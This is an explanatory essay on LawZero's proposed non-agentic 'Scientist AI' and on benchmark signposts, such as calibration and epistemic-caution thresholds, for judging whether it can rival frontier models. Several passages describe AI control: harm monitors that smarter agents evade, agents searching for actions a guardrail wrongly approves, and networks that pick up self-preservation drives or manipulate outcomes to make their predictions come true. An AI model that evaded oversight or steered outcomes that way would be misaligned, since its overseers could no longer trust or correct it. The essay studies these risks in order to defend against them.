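# Signposts that a non-agentic Bayesian world model is becoming competitive with frontier AI systems

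## What is being compared, and what a signpost has to show

The Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, without having goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, conceived the idea and launched LawZero, a nonprofit that hopes to build one. The natural comparison is with frontier systems, the most capable general AI systems available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these systems and increasingly sell them as agents, which plan and act toward a goal with little supervision.

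Developers train a frontier system in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for responses that people like or for tasks it completes. Bengio objects to both stages. Human writing reflects human drives, including self-preservation, and a network that imitates it may pick them up. He thinks rewarding outcomes makes the problem worse, because the network learns to bring those outcomes about, sometimes by means nobody asked for.

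*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) instead proposes a model that generates theories to explain its data, joined to a component that answers questions by computing probabilities from those theories. The system is meant to help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and do the research needed to build even smarter AI safely. The paper makes its case without equations, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) supplies along with a more definite design.

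All of this would matter little if the resulting model were far weaker than the systems it has to check or replace. Critics say it will come too late to do either, and Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying anyway. Who is right depends partly on things we can measure.

### How the design turns text into probabilities

The design starts from the same raw text that frontier systems learn from but labels it differently. In a step LawZero calls contextualization, software rewrites each source to keep "source S claimed X" separate from "X is true". For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualized dataset records that the Society stated this in 2025. Such a record is called a communication act, and it is true whether or not the Society's claim is. Text that claims nothing, such as "Hello!", can also be recorded this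 way, because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. The dataset uses plain factual syntax only for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has actually run, and proven theorems. Everything else is treated as a communication act by default.

In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers would decide whether each database counts as verified, and would not need to judge individual statements. How the software would do the rest is still open. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

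The part that learns from this dataset is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" as input and 0.05 as output. The number to aim for is a posterior, meaning the probability that follows from a prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Write P₀ for the prior, a spread of belief over possible causal accounts of the world that favours accounts with short descriptions, and Dₙ for the n records in the dataset. The target for a statement y in context x is then

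Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

and the Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), approximates it. Training minimises a loss that reaches zero only when Q equals Pₙ on every question. Nobody can calculate Pₙ directly, because the space of possible accounts is far too large, so training has to approach it indirectly, by penalising answers that fit the records badly or fail to cohere with one another. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor of this kind honest, in a narrow sense: its number depends on the prior, the model class and the data, and on nothing that happens after the answer goes out. An honest Predictor can still be wrong when the data are thin.

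A single pass through a neural network is fast but often gives incoherent answers, so the design adds a second learned component, the Explainer. It proposes latent statements, which might help explain the question but whose truth nobody observes directly. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, the Explainer might propose that a particular proof sketch works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor gives the sketch a probability of 0.6, and gives the conjecture 0.95 if the sketch works and 0.3 if it does not. The averaged answer is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. When there are too many combinations of latent statements to evaluate, the Explainer samples a few sets, the Predictor evaluates each one, and the system averages the results. The Explainer only selects which statements to consider and does not determine whether they are true.

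When the contextualized data contain a communication act claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the latent statements that explain it. Without this rule, the Predictor would not be trained to estimate facts about politics or psychology, because nearly all text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of communication acts.

The last part is the guardrail, which can withhold an answer. Before releasing a probability q, the scaffold (LawZero's name for the ordinary code around the Predictor) queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if q is released and the probability of that harm if nothing is released. The scaffold compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number when the difference reaches a chosen threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would yield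 five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If we assume a 1% chance of harm without a release, the release would raise the log-odds of harm from about −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of roughly 3.7. The same check can run on an action that somebody else's agent proposes, which is the use LawZero wants to reach first.

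### Why LawZero calls it non-agentic

A system can predict what agents do without being an agent. LawZero wants the Predictor to forecast people, markets and the effects of its own answers as a climate model forecasts storms, with no stake in the outcome. If anything secures this, it is a training rule called consequence-invariance. Under this rule, the training signal can depend on how well the Predictor fits a fixed set of past records, but not on what happened, or would happen, after it gave an answer. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who has to predict Brazil's World Cup result while playing for Brazil. He can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a loss and then throwing the game. The rule bans reinforcement learning on real-world effects, as well as less obvious ways of training on those effects, such as choosing among saved copies of the network by how accurate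 each one turned out after release.

A Predictor trained under this rule can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on these forecasts. The label "non-agentic" applies only to the Predictor. Scaffold code can call the Predictor alongside an ordinary agent, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system may be agentic.

The rule doesn't require a Predictor to predict well, though. A function that returned 0.5 for every question would satisfy the formal definition. The 2026 paper's main theorem is also about safety. It bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of loss before training starts, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Both could be tiny even for a Predictor that predicts poorly.

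The accuracy argument is the one that bears on knowledge, and it is asymptotic, meaning that Q approaches Pₙ given enough data and computation. The paper assumes this convergence on the questions users will ask, and leaves corrections for finite data and computation out of scope. Bengio and colleagues also claim that the design loses none of the expressive power of ordinary language models, since next-word prediction could in principle be recovered from a Predictor that comes close to its target. They class this as an engineering requirement and say they do not verify it empirically. The asymptotic argument would hold whether the design needed a thousand times as much computation as a frontier system to reach the same accuracy or a tenth as much.

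Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects better capability for the same data and computation, because the design forces structured reasoning and because models that capture causes work better in unfamiliar situations. He offered no head-to-head result to support this.

### What LawZero has to work with

LawZero started with $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World, a Turkish news broadcaster. In the 2026 interview, Bengio said it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and that he was confident of reaching hundreds of millions soon, based on negotiations with several governments. He called even that "peanuts" next to what the leading companies have, and he thinks training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating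 core components of the Scientist AI at scale, but did not say how much.

Bengio estimates that the funds should cover a proof of concept, and the plan has two tracks. In the first, LawZero trains small models from scratch, below roughly 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), using the new objective and contextualized data. It then compares each with a freely downloadable model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it takes a larger model trained by someone else and continues the training under the new objective, which costs far less but gives up the mathematical guarantees. In both tracks, LawZero hopes to reduce deception without reducing capability. The contextualization software and a small guardrail should come first. An agent built on the same principles might take years rather than months.

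LawZero's research page lists no results from either track. Its three papers are the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design, and an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The experiment tested whether those models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations, which bears on safety but not on whether a Scientist AI works. The page shows no trained Scientist AI and no benchmark score for one, and the July 2026 paper is entirely theoretical, so there are no numbers yet to compare with those of frontier systems.

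### Three meanings of "competitive"

People who disagree about whether the Scientist AI can compete may mean different things by "compete". The lowest bar is being good enough to check a frontier agent's actions before they take effect. At that bar, the alternatives are the monitors that companies already use, and Bengio describes two sorts. One is a small classifier that predicts particular harms, but a smarter agent can learn to evade it. The other is a full-scale language model, which may be capable enough but which he does not trust to be honest. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, remarked that Anthropic seemed to have settled on having its Mythos model monitor itself. Wiblin argued that a weaker monitor built in a different way could be worth having simply because it is independent, and Bengio agreed.

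Bengio's statements leave it unclear how smart the guardrail has to be. According to TRT World, he told the Guardian that it must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Taken literally, this means that a guardrail for a frontier agent must itself be at the frontier, and the requirement rises with every new model. He was milder in the 2026 interview, saying that a guardrail needs less computation because it specialises in predicting harm, but that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could still find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves.

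The two statements are consistent if "smart" means good at foreseeing the harm in the actions being considered. That is probably the sensible reading, but subtle code is a difficult case, because predicting what it will do may take nearly as much skill as writing it. Bengio's partial answer is that the system also estimates how reliable its harm estimate is, and can reject an action when that estimate is unreliable. Ignorance then makes the system less useful before it makes it less safe. The system can only reject so many actions this way, because no company would keep a guardrail that rejected half of them.

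A higher bar is answering scientific questions well enough to compete with a frontier system that a researcher could ask instead. Caution alone will not be enough. Wiblin worried that the Predictor might answer "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics and the hard sciences. Bengio replied that a system lacking the evidence should give a probability far from 0 and 1. That is right for safety but does not much help a chemist choosing between two syntheses. The Predictor therefore needs scientific knowledge, but it would not have to operate a web browser or run a laboratory. Researchers might also accept somewhat less knowledge in exchange for probabilities they can rely on. Bengio expects the earliest users to come from fields where unreliable systems are too risky to deploy, and where a modest loss of capability would therefore do less commercial harm.

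The highest bar is replacing frontier agents altogether. The way to do this is to use the Predictor to estimate, for each candidate action, how probable it is that the action achieves the user's goal and also a safety goal, and to build a policy from those estimates. The Predictor could learn the consequences of actions from records of any agent's behaviour, its own or another's. Bengio says that the safety mathematics carries over to this version, but the 2026 paper does not show this and places the design of such an agent beyond its scope. He also says that such an agent needs a network and a training budget comparable to the state of the art. LawZero could not pay for these alone, so companies, governments or much larger donors would have to fund them.

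A result can matter a lot for one of these bars and little for another. For example, a Predictor that spots dangerous laboratory protocols better than existing monitors would be strong evidence on the guardrail question, but it would leave open whether anyone could build a useful AI software engineer on top of it.

### Four tests for a signpost

A signpost is a measurable result, with a threshold stated in advance, that should change one's estimate of whether the design will become competitive. Six candidates cover most of what could go right or wrong: accuracy and calibration on hard questions, separating truth from what people say, capability gained per unit of training computation, handling more hypotheses and larger causal graphs, predicting events and experiments before anyone knows the outcome, and the cost of answering one question. (Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities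 and frequencies: of the statements given 80%, about 80% are true.)

In LawZero's papers, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, whether they are logically consistent when statements contradict or entail one another, and whether they differ between a question about a fact and an otherwise identical question about whether somebody asserted it. They set no pass marks for these tests. Their definition of epistemic caution comes closest, since it identifies questions on which the Predictor gives an answer a high probability but the posterior probability is lower. At a setting of 0.1, for instance, an answer above 0.95 counts as a failure if the posterior is below 0.9, and a designer could require failures on fewer than 1% of questions. But they don't choose values for the setting or the failure rate, and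 nobody can compute the posterior, so the definition can't be used directly as a measurement. The thresholds in the following sections are therefore new proposals that LawZero has not endorsed. Anyone who finds a threshold too strict or too lax can change it and still use the same measurement.

How much attention a signpost deserves depends partly on its lead time, the time between seeing it and the date by which a decision based on it must take effect. Suppose a funding decision must take effect by the end of 2028 to make any difference. A result in mid-2027 has a lead time of eighteen months, which is too short for a government that needs two years to find the money and secure the chips.

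It depends also on diagnostic value, which is how much likelier the result is if the design will become competitive than if it will not. Take someone who gives the design a 20% chance of success. A result arrives that had a probability of 0.8 if the design will succeed and 0.4 if it will not. By Bayes' rule the new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%.

The result was twice as likely under success as under failure, and it raised the estimate by thirteen points. That is useful evidence, but it would not settle an argument over a billion dollars. If LawZero had run the test and missed the threshold, the estimate would have fallen to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 8%, so in this example a miss is more informative than a hit.

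Raising the probability of success from 20% to 50% takes a result that is four times as likely if the design succeeds as if it fails. Two results that are each twice as likely would also be enough, if they were independent given whether the design succeeds. Most of the six signposts would not be independent, because one good training run could produce several of them. Some impressive results are about as likely if the design fails as if it succeeds. For example, if LawZero fine-tunes a strong existing model and it then scores well on general knowledge, the score mostly reflects what the model already knew, and would have been similar with a useless training objective.

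A signpost should also resist gaming, meaning that its score should not easily rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the freely downloadable models his team at LawZero tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on anything at all, and he suspects that they had overfitted the benchmarks. A fine-tuned Scientist AI could therefore look worse than the model it came from even if its objective were excellent. Results can also be skewed in LawZero's favour, even unintentionally. An organisation that has to persuade donors and governments will be tempted to report the question sets on which its system does well, which is one reason to fix the questions and the threshold before anybody sees a score.

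Signposts also differ in how much money, computation, expert labour and time they take to measure. Running a finished model on a few thousand existing questions is cheap. A fair comparison of training objectives needs two training runs at every model size, and the expense adds up quickly on LawZero's budget. Forecasting tests use little computation, but they can't be scored until the events have happened, which shortens the lead time.

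## Answering questions nearly as well as frontier models, with checked calibration

The most direct way to compare a finished Predictor with a frontier system is to ask both many hard questions whose answers are already known. Questions about the future need a separate test. The Predictor answers with probabilities, so the comparison has to score probabilities, and the choice of scoring method can change which system wins.

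### Why good calibration is cheap

Accuracy is the share of questions a system gets right. If the system gives probabilities for true-or-false statements, we can count an answer as right when it puts more than 50% on the correct side. An answer of 51% then counts the same as one of 99%, so accuracy ignores the system's degree of confidence, which is most of what the Predictor is meant to provide.

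Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which accuracy does not measure. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a system gives 200 answers at about 90% confidence and gets 160 of them right, that bin has a gap of ten percentage points. The result depends on where one draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify the choice.

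A system can have zero calibration error without being able to tell true statements from false ones. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to each of 1,000 statements, half of which are true. All its answers fall in one bin, and half the statements in that bin are true, so the error is zero. The same can happen when a system gives its own answers and states its confidence in each one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy gives zero error, even though right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

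Proper scoring rules close this loophole. They are scores for probabilities that are best in expectation when one reports what one believes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to whatever turned out to be the case. Lower is better for both. If a system always puts probability c on the answer it prefers, and is right with frequency a, its expected Brier score is

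(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero when c = a. The second term doesn't depend on what the system reports and shrinks only if the system gets more answers right. For Model A, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25, its maximum.

Suppose Model B assigns 90% probability to its preferred answer and is right 90% of the time, while Model C assigns 99% and is right 92% of the time.

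| | States | Is right | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| Model C | 99% | 92% | 7 points | 0.0785 | 0.378 |
| Model C, corrected | 92% | 92% | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.279 |

C has the better Brier score but B has the better log score, because the two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. The Brier penalty for a mistake is never more than 1, so C's greater confidence adds little to its total. The log penalty is about 4.6 for each of C's mistakes and about 2.3 for each of B's, so C's eight mistakes in a hundred add up to a larger penalty than B's ten.

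The disagreement disappears once somebody replaces C's 99% with 92%. A thousand questions with known answers would be enough to estimate C's accuracy to within about two points. The corrected C beats B on both scores. B can't be improved the same way, because getting from 90% to 92% would require more information about which statements are true. Accuracy is therefore the harder half of this signpost. If we compared B with the uncorrected C, we might credit B with an advantage that this correction could remove in an afternoon.

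Real systems vary their confidence from one answer to the next. Correction can adjust the confidence given to a group of answers, but it can't sort the answers into more and less reliable groups. Suppose C could sort its answers into two equal groups, one right 98% of the time and the other 86%. It would still be right 92% of the time overall, but stating those two numbers would lower its Brier score to 0.070. If C instead gives the same 99% to good answers and bad ones, correction can at best change them all to 92%.

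### Where frontier models stand in late 2026

Some familiar tests are now too easy to measure much. On the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on 198 graduate-level science questions, while experts with PhDs score 65%. At that score, a model gets about seven questions wrong, which is too few to show much about its calibration.

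Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, which span dozens of subjects, and each model has to give both an answer and its confidence in it. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, the top entry answered 54.8% correctly with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two entries answered 46.5% and 46.4% correctly, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. (The last of these appears to be Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, based on a May table in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.) So we can infer very little about a frontier model's calibration from its accuracy.

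Scale's error differs slightly from the one defined above. It squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. A model would get an error of 39 points if it stated about 94% confidence on every question and got 54.8% of them right. That is bad, but it improves on Scale's first published results, in which the models had accuracies below 10% and errors above 80 points.

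The way the exam was built probably exaggerates the problem, at least for the older models. Contributors could only submit questions that several frontier models of the time had failed. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong, and it would look very overconfident if tested only on those questions. The filter also favors systems unlike the models used for filtering, which would include the Scientist AI.

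The exam also contains errors. Scale expects frontier models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original questions, and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, maintains a version it keeps correcting. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, the best model was answering about 80% correctly by November.

Other tests penalise wrong answers but not abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

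If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined or only partly answered another 10%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Carbon's rate is 11%, which implies that it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about 5%, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Of the questions each model answered in full, Carbon got about 93% right and Fable 5.1 got about 76% right. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate than Carbon, at 4%.

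This matters for LawZero because declining to answer when unsure is supposed to be one of the Scientist AI's strengths, and a model from an ordinary company can already do it fairly well. But on this test, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure, so it only has to judge whether its answer is more likely right than wrong, whereas a guardrail needs to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

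Newer models don't always abstain better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Safety refusals can also lower a model's score without any change in what it knows. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI measured Claude Fable 5 at 93% on GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%. A Scientist AI would have the same problem, because its guardrail will withhold some answers about toxins and pathogens. A fair test would therefore compare the Predictor without its guardrail to a frontier model that has a fallback for its refusals.

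### Does post-training spoil calibration, and can anyone repair it?

AI companies publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For every family, the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did cover calibration, and showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback changed it.

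Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes them more accurate but less well calibrated. Benchmark scoring contributes to the loss of calibration. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a company that trains its models for high scores trains them to guess.

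Models trained to reason step by step seem to have the same problem. Companies usually train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident, and finds that their stated confidences cluster at a few values shared by right and wrong answers. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because adjusting the stated confidences afterward can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same value.

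On balance, post-training often harms calibration, but how much depends on the model and on how its confidence is measured. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites contrary work in which instruction-tuned or reasoning-trained models were better calibrated. Some of the conflict may arise because studies measure different things. Confidence can be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to words or from the number it states when asked, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. Timing also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a model states before it starts reasoning, which estimates whether it can solve the problem at all, from the confidence it states about a finished answer.

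The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted on questions with known answers. For Model C, dividing by 1.9 lowers log-odds of about 4.6 to about 2.4, which turns a probability of 99% into 92%. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the method as widely used and often more effective than techniques applied during training.

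Temperature scaling works much less well when the test questions differ from those used to fit it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a strong baseline but finds it insufficient in that case. Suppose someone fits the correction for Model C on physics questions and then applies it to pharmacology questions, where the answers C gives with 99% confidence are right only 80% of the time. The correction lowers the stated confidence to 92%, which is still twelve points too high.

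Further training can improve calibration in ways that rescaling can't. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reads confidence directly from the network instead of asking the model to write a number, and reports that accuracy and calibration improve together on mathematics and code. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence turned most of its errors into low-confidence errors without hurting its reasoning. The paper suggests that the pretrained model already had the information needed to do this, and that training made it easier to read off. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) also improved calibration without reducing accuracy, though on fairly easy questions such as school arithmetic and commonsense multiple choice.

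All this weakens the case that only a new kind of AI can give trustworthy probabilities. A company that wants a better-calibrated frontier model can try several methods that look far cheaper than training a Scientist AI from scratch. LawZero has a better argument for unfamiliar subjects, where a correction fitted on other subjects fails but a system trained from the start to estimate probabilities might stay calibrated. Nobody has tested this yet, but a comparison could easily include it.

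### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues want more than good calibration on average. Their further condition, epistemic caution, limits how often the Predictor is nearly certain when the posterior is not, and it applies at both ends of the scale. For a chosen margin ρ (the Greek letter rho), an answer Q fails in either of two cases:

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ

With ρ = 0.02, an answer below 1% fails if the posterior is above 2%. The guardrail depends on accuracy in this low range. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of harm and the Predictor outputs 0.5%, the scaffold may allow an action it should have stopped.

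Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior. A failing answer is off by more than ρ/2, so if large discrepancies become rare, failures do too. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers questions in aggregate, and that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. This is a concern for a guardrail, because a clever agent looking for an action that gets approved is in effect searching for those questions.

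They suggest handling the remaining error with a safety margin. If the Predictor's answers are usually within δ (delta) of the posterior, the scaffold should require an answer below 1% − δ before concluding that the posterior chance of harm is below 1%. This only works if δ is small, because with δ at one percentage point, no answer could be low enough.

Nobody can compute the posterior, and we can't measure caution on a single statement by looking up the truth instead. If the evidence makes a statement 70% likely, the statement is still either true or false, and we can't confirm from either outcome that 70% was the right number.

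Averaging over many answers can hide the failures we are looking for. Suppose the Predictor answers 99% to 1,000 statements, but the posterior is practically 1 for 950 of them and 0.8 for the other 50. We should expect 950 + 40 = 990 to be true, so the answers are perfectly calibrated as a group, although 50 of them fail the caution test badly. We would find those 50 only if they had something in common, such as coming from the same field, and we checked that group separately.

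In small artificial problems, one can calculate the posterior exactly and count the failures. For real scientific questions, the best available substitute is to count the wrong answers among those the Predictor is nearly certain of.

### What it costs to check near-certain answers

This check soon requires many trials, because errors among near-certain answers should be rare. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester who sees no errors in n trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

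To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 near-certain answers are wrong, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 near-certain answers without a single error, or about 47,000 with one error. If the Predictor is near-certain about a third of the statements it sees, getting 30,000 near-certain answers takes about 90,000 statements.

Existing benchmarks are much smaller than this. A perfect score on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam would only establish an error rate below about 1 in 800, and on GPQA Diamond, one below 1.5%.

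The answer key is an even bigger obstacle. If 1% of its answers are wrong, a flawless Predictor will appear to make 300 errors in 30,000 trials, and experts will have to check each one. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each question it kept. At that rate, 30,000 questions would cost $6 million, about a sixth of what LawZero had raised. Easier questions would cost less. A computer could generate statements about arithmetic or program outputs for almost nothing, but a Predictor that never errs on arithmetic may still be overconfident about toxicology.

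Independence is also harder to get than it sounds. Thirty paraphrases of one fact count as one trial, because a Predictor that misunderstands the fact will probably get all thirty wrong.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable requirement for a guardrail, because even at that rate an agent that takes a million actions would meet about a hundred mistaken near-certain judgments. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that frontier models sometimes take very low-probability actions, and that standard calibration measures miss these actions entirely.

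### A threshold

The comparison should score both systems on how well they judge the same statements, not on their confidence in their own answers. A model that gets every question wrong and gives each answer 0% confidence would earn a perfect Brier score. This rules out the most obvious use of the Humanity's Last Exam results, which is to compare how well each system judges its own answers.

In one workable version of the test, an independent organisation writes 5,000 questions in mathematics, the sciences, medicine and engineering, and publishes none of them. For each question, a coin flip decides whether the statement to be judged contains the right answer or a plausible wrong one. The Bayesian world model is compared with whichever frontier model does best on the date of the test. The testers first recalibrate the frontier model on another 1,000 statements, using whichever way of extracting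 its confidence works best. Both systems may reason before giving a probability, but neither may search the web.

The Predictor should then meet two conditions. The first is that its Brier score improves on Model A's by at least 90% as much as the frontier model's does. Model A answers 50% to everything and scores 0.25. If the frontier model were Model C, its improvement after correction would be 0.25 − 0.0736 = 0.176. Model B improves by 0.16, or 91% as much, so it would just pass. In this example, "nearly as well" means being right 90% of the time when the frontier model is right 92% of the time. With 5,000 statements, the difference between the two Brier scores would have a standard error of about 0.005, while a Predictor exactly at the pass mark would trail the frontier model by about 0.018.

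The other condition is a proxy for epistemic caution. The Predictor should give at least 1,000 answers above 99% or below 1%, with no more than 12 wrong. Twelve errors in 1,000 puts the error rate below 2% with 95% confidence, and a well-calibrated Predictor would usually pass. Model C's raw answers would fail by a wide margin, with about 80 errors. Model B would also fail, because it never gives an answer above 90%. The condition is meant to exclude such models, since a guardrail that never puts the chance of harm below 10% can't approve anything. LawZero could recalibrate the Predictor for the Brier comparison, but the caution check should use its raw answers, because the scaffold acts on those.

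A fixed pass mark, though simpler, would soon be too low to count as competitive. A Predictor that scored 90% on GPQA Diamond would now be six percentage points behind the best model. The log score is worth publishing alongside the Brier score, but it is a poor basis for a pass mark because a single error in the answer key can add more than nine points if the Predictor was 99.99% sure of the correct answer.

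### How much a pass or a miss would tell us

Writing the 6,000 statements would cost about $1.2 million, at $200 each. That is a lot for LawZero but little for a government considering spending hundreds of millions. Running the two systems would cost far less.

Keeping the questions private guards against developers training on the test, which may be a smaller problem than people fear. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public questions in its factual test averaged 0.2 points lower than scores on the private ones. The choice of subjects matters more. A test heavy in mathematics would favor a system whose cleanest data are proven theorems, so someone other than LawZero should choose the subjects. LawZero also shouldn't choose the frontier model or decide how to ask for its confidence, since a clumsy prompt can make a frontier model look bad.

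A pass would be stronger evidence if LawZero trained the system from scratch than if it fine-tuned a strong existing model. A fine-tuned model would inherit most of its knowledge, so it might pass the accuracy condition with a probability of 0.8 if the design will succeed and 0.6 if it will not. These numbers are guesses, but under them a pass would raise a 20% estimate that the design will succeed to only 25%. For a Predictor trained from scratch at full scale, 0.7 and 0.1 seem more reasonable, and a pass would raise the same estimate to 64%. Bengio and colleagues don't intend to start the real Predictor from a pretrained language model, though they accept that experiments that do so could serve as evidence.

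Missing this signpost can also mean little, because LawZero's first from-scratch models will be small and would almost certainly lose to the best frontier model even if the training objective were excellent. The caution condition is more informative at this stage, since a small model can know little and still be right when it is nearly certain. It would be more informative still if the testers left one field, such as pharmacology, out of the frontier model's recalibration. If the Predictor's near-certain answers proved reliable in that field and the frontier model's did not, that would support LawZero's argument about unfamiliar subjects, even if the Predictor were much less accurate.

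Of the three meanings of "competitive", this signpost is most relevant to answering scientific questions, less relevant to guardrails, and barely relevant to replacing agents.

Its main weakness is that the most informative result would come late. LawZero could run the test on a fine-tuned model within weeks of finishing it, but a pass by that version would be the least informative. A full-scale Predictor trained from scratch would have to pass for the result to be most informative, and by then somebody would already have spent the billions that Bengio thinks such a model needs.

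## Telling what is true from what people say

LawZero is betting that a Predictor trained on contextualized data will report the truth even when most of its training text repeats an error. This idea most sets the Scientist AI apart from an ordinary language model, which learns to continue text and so does best by repeating the error. Even a small Predictor could test the idea.

Early language models repeated common human misconceptions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They thought that fine-tuning models with objectives other than imitating text would improve truthfulness more than making models larger, and companies have since fine-tuned their models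 heavily.

LawZero thinks this kind of repair gets harder as the errors multiply. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. Each copy would push an ordinary model further toward the error and make the error harder to fix. The paper argues that a model trained on contextualized data would only learn more from each copy about the people who say such things. LawZero has published no experiment on contextualized data that supports this prediction.

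### Why facts should win, and why they might not

The prediction depends on two premises. Bengio and colleagues argue for both informally and say that anyone who builds the system should test them.

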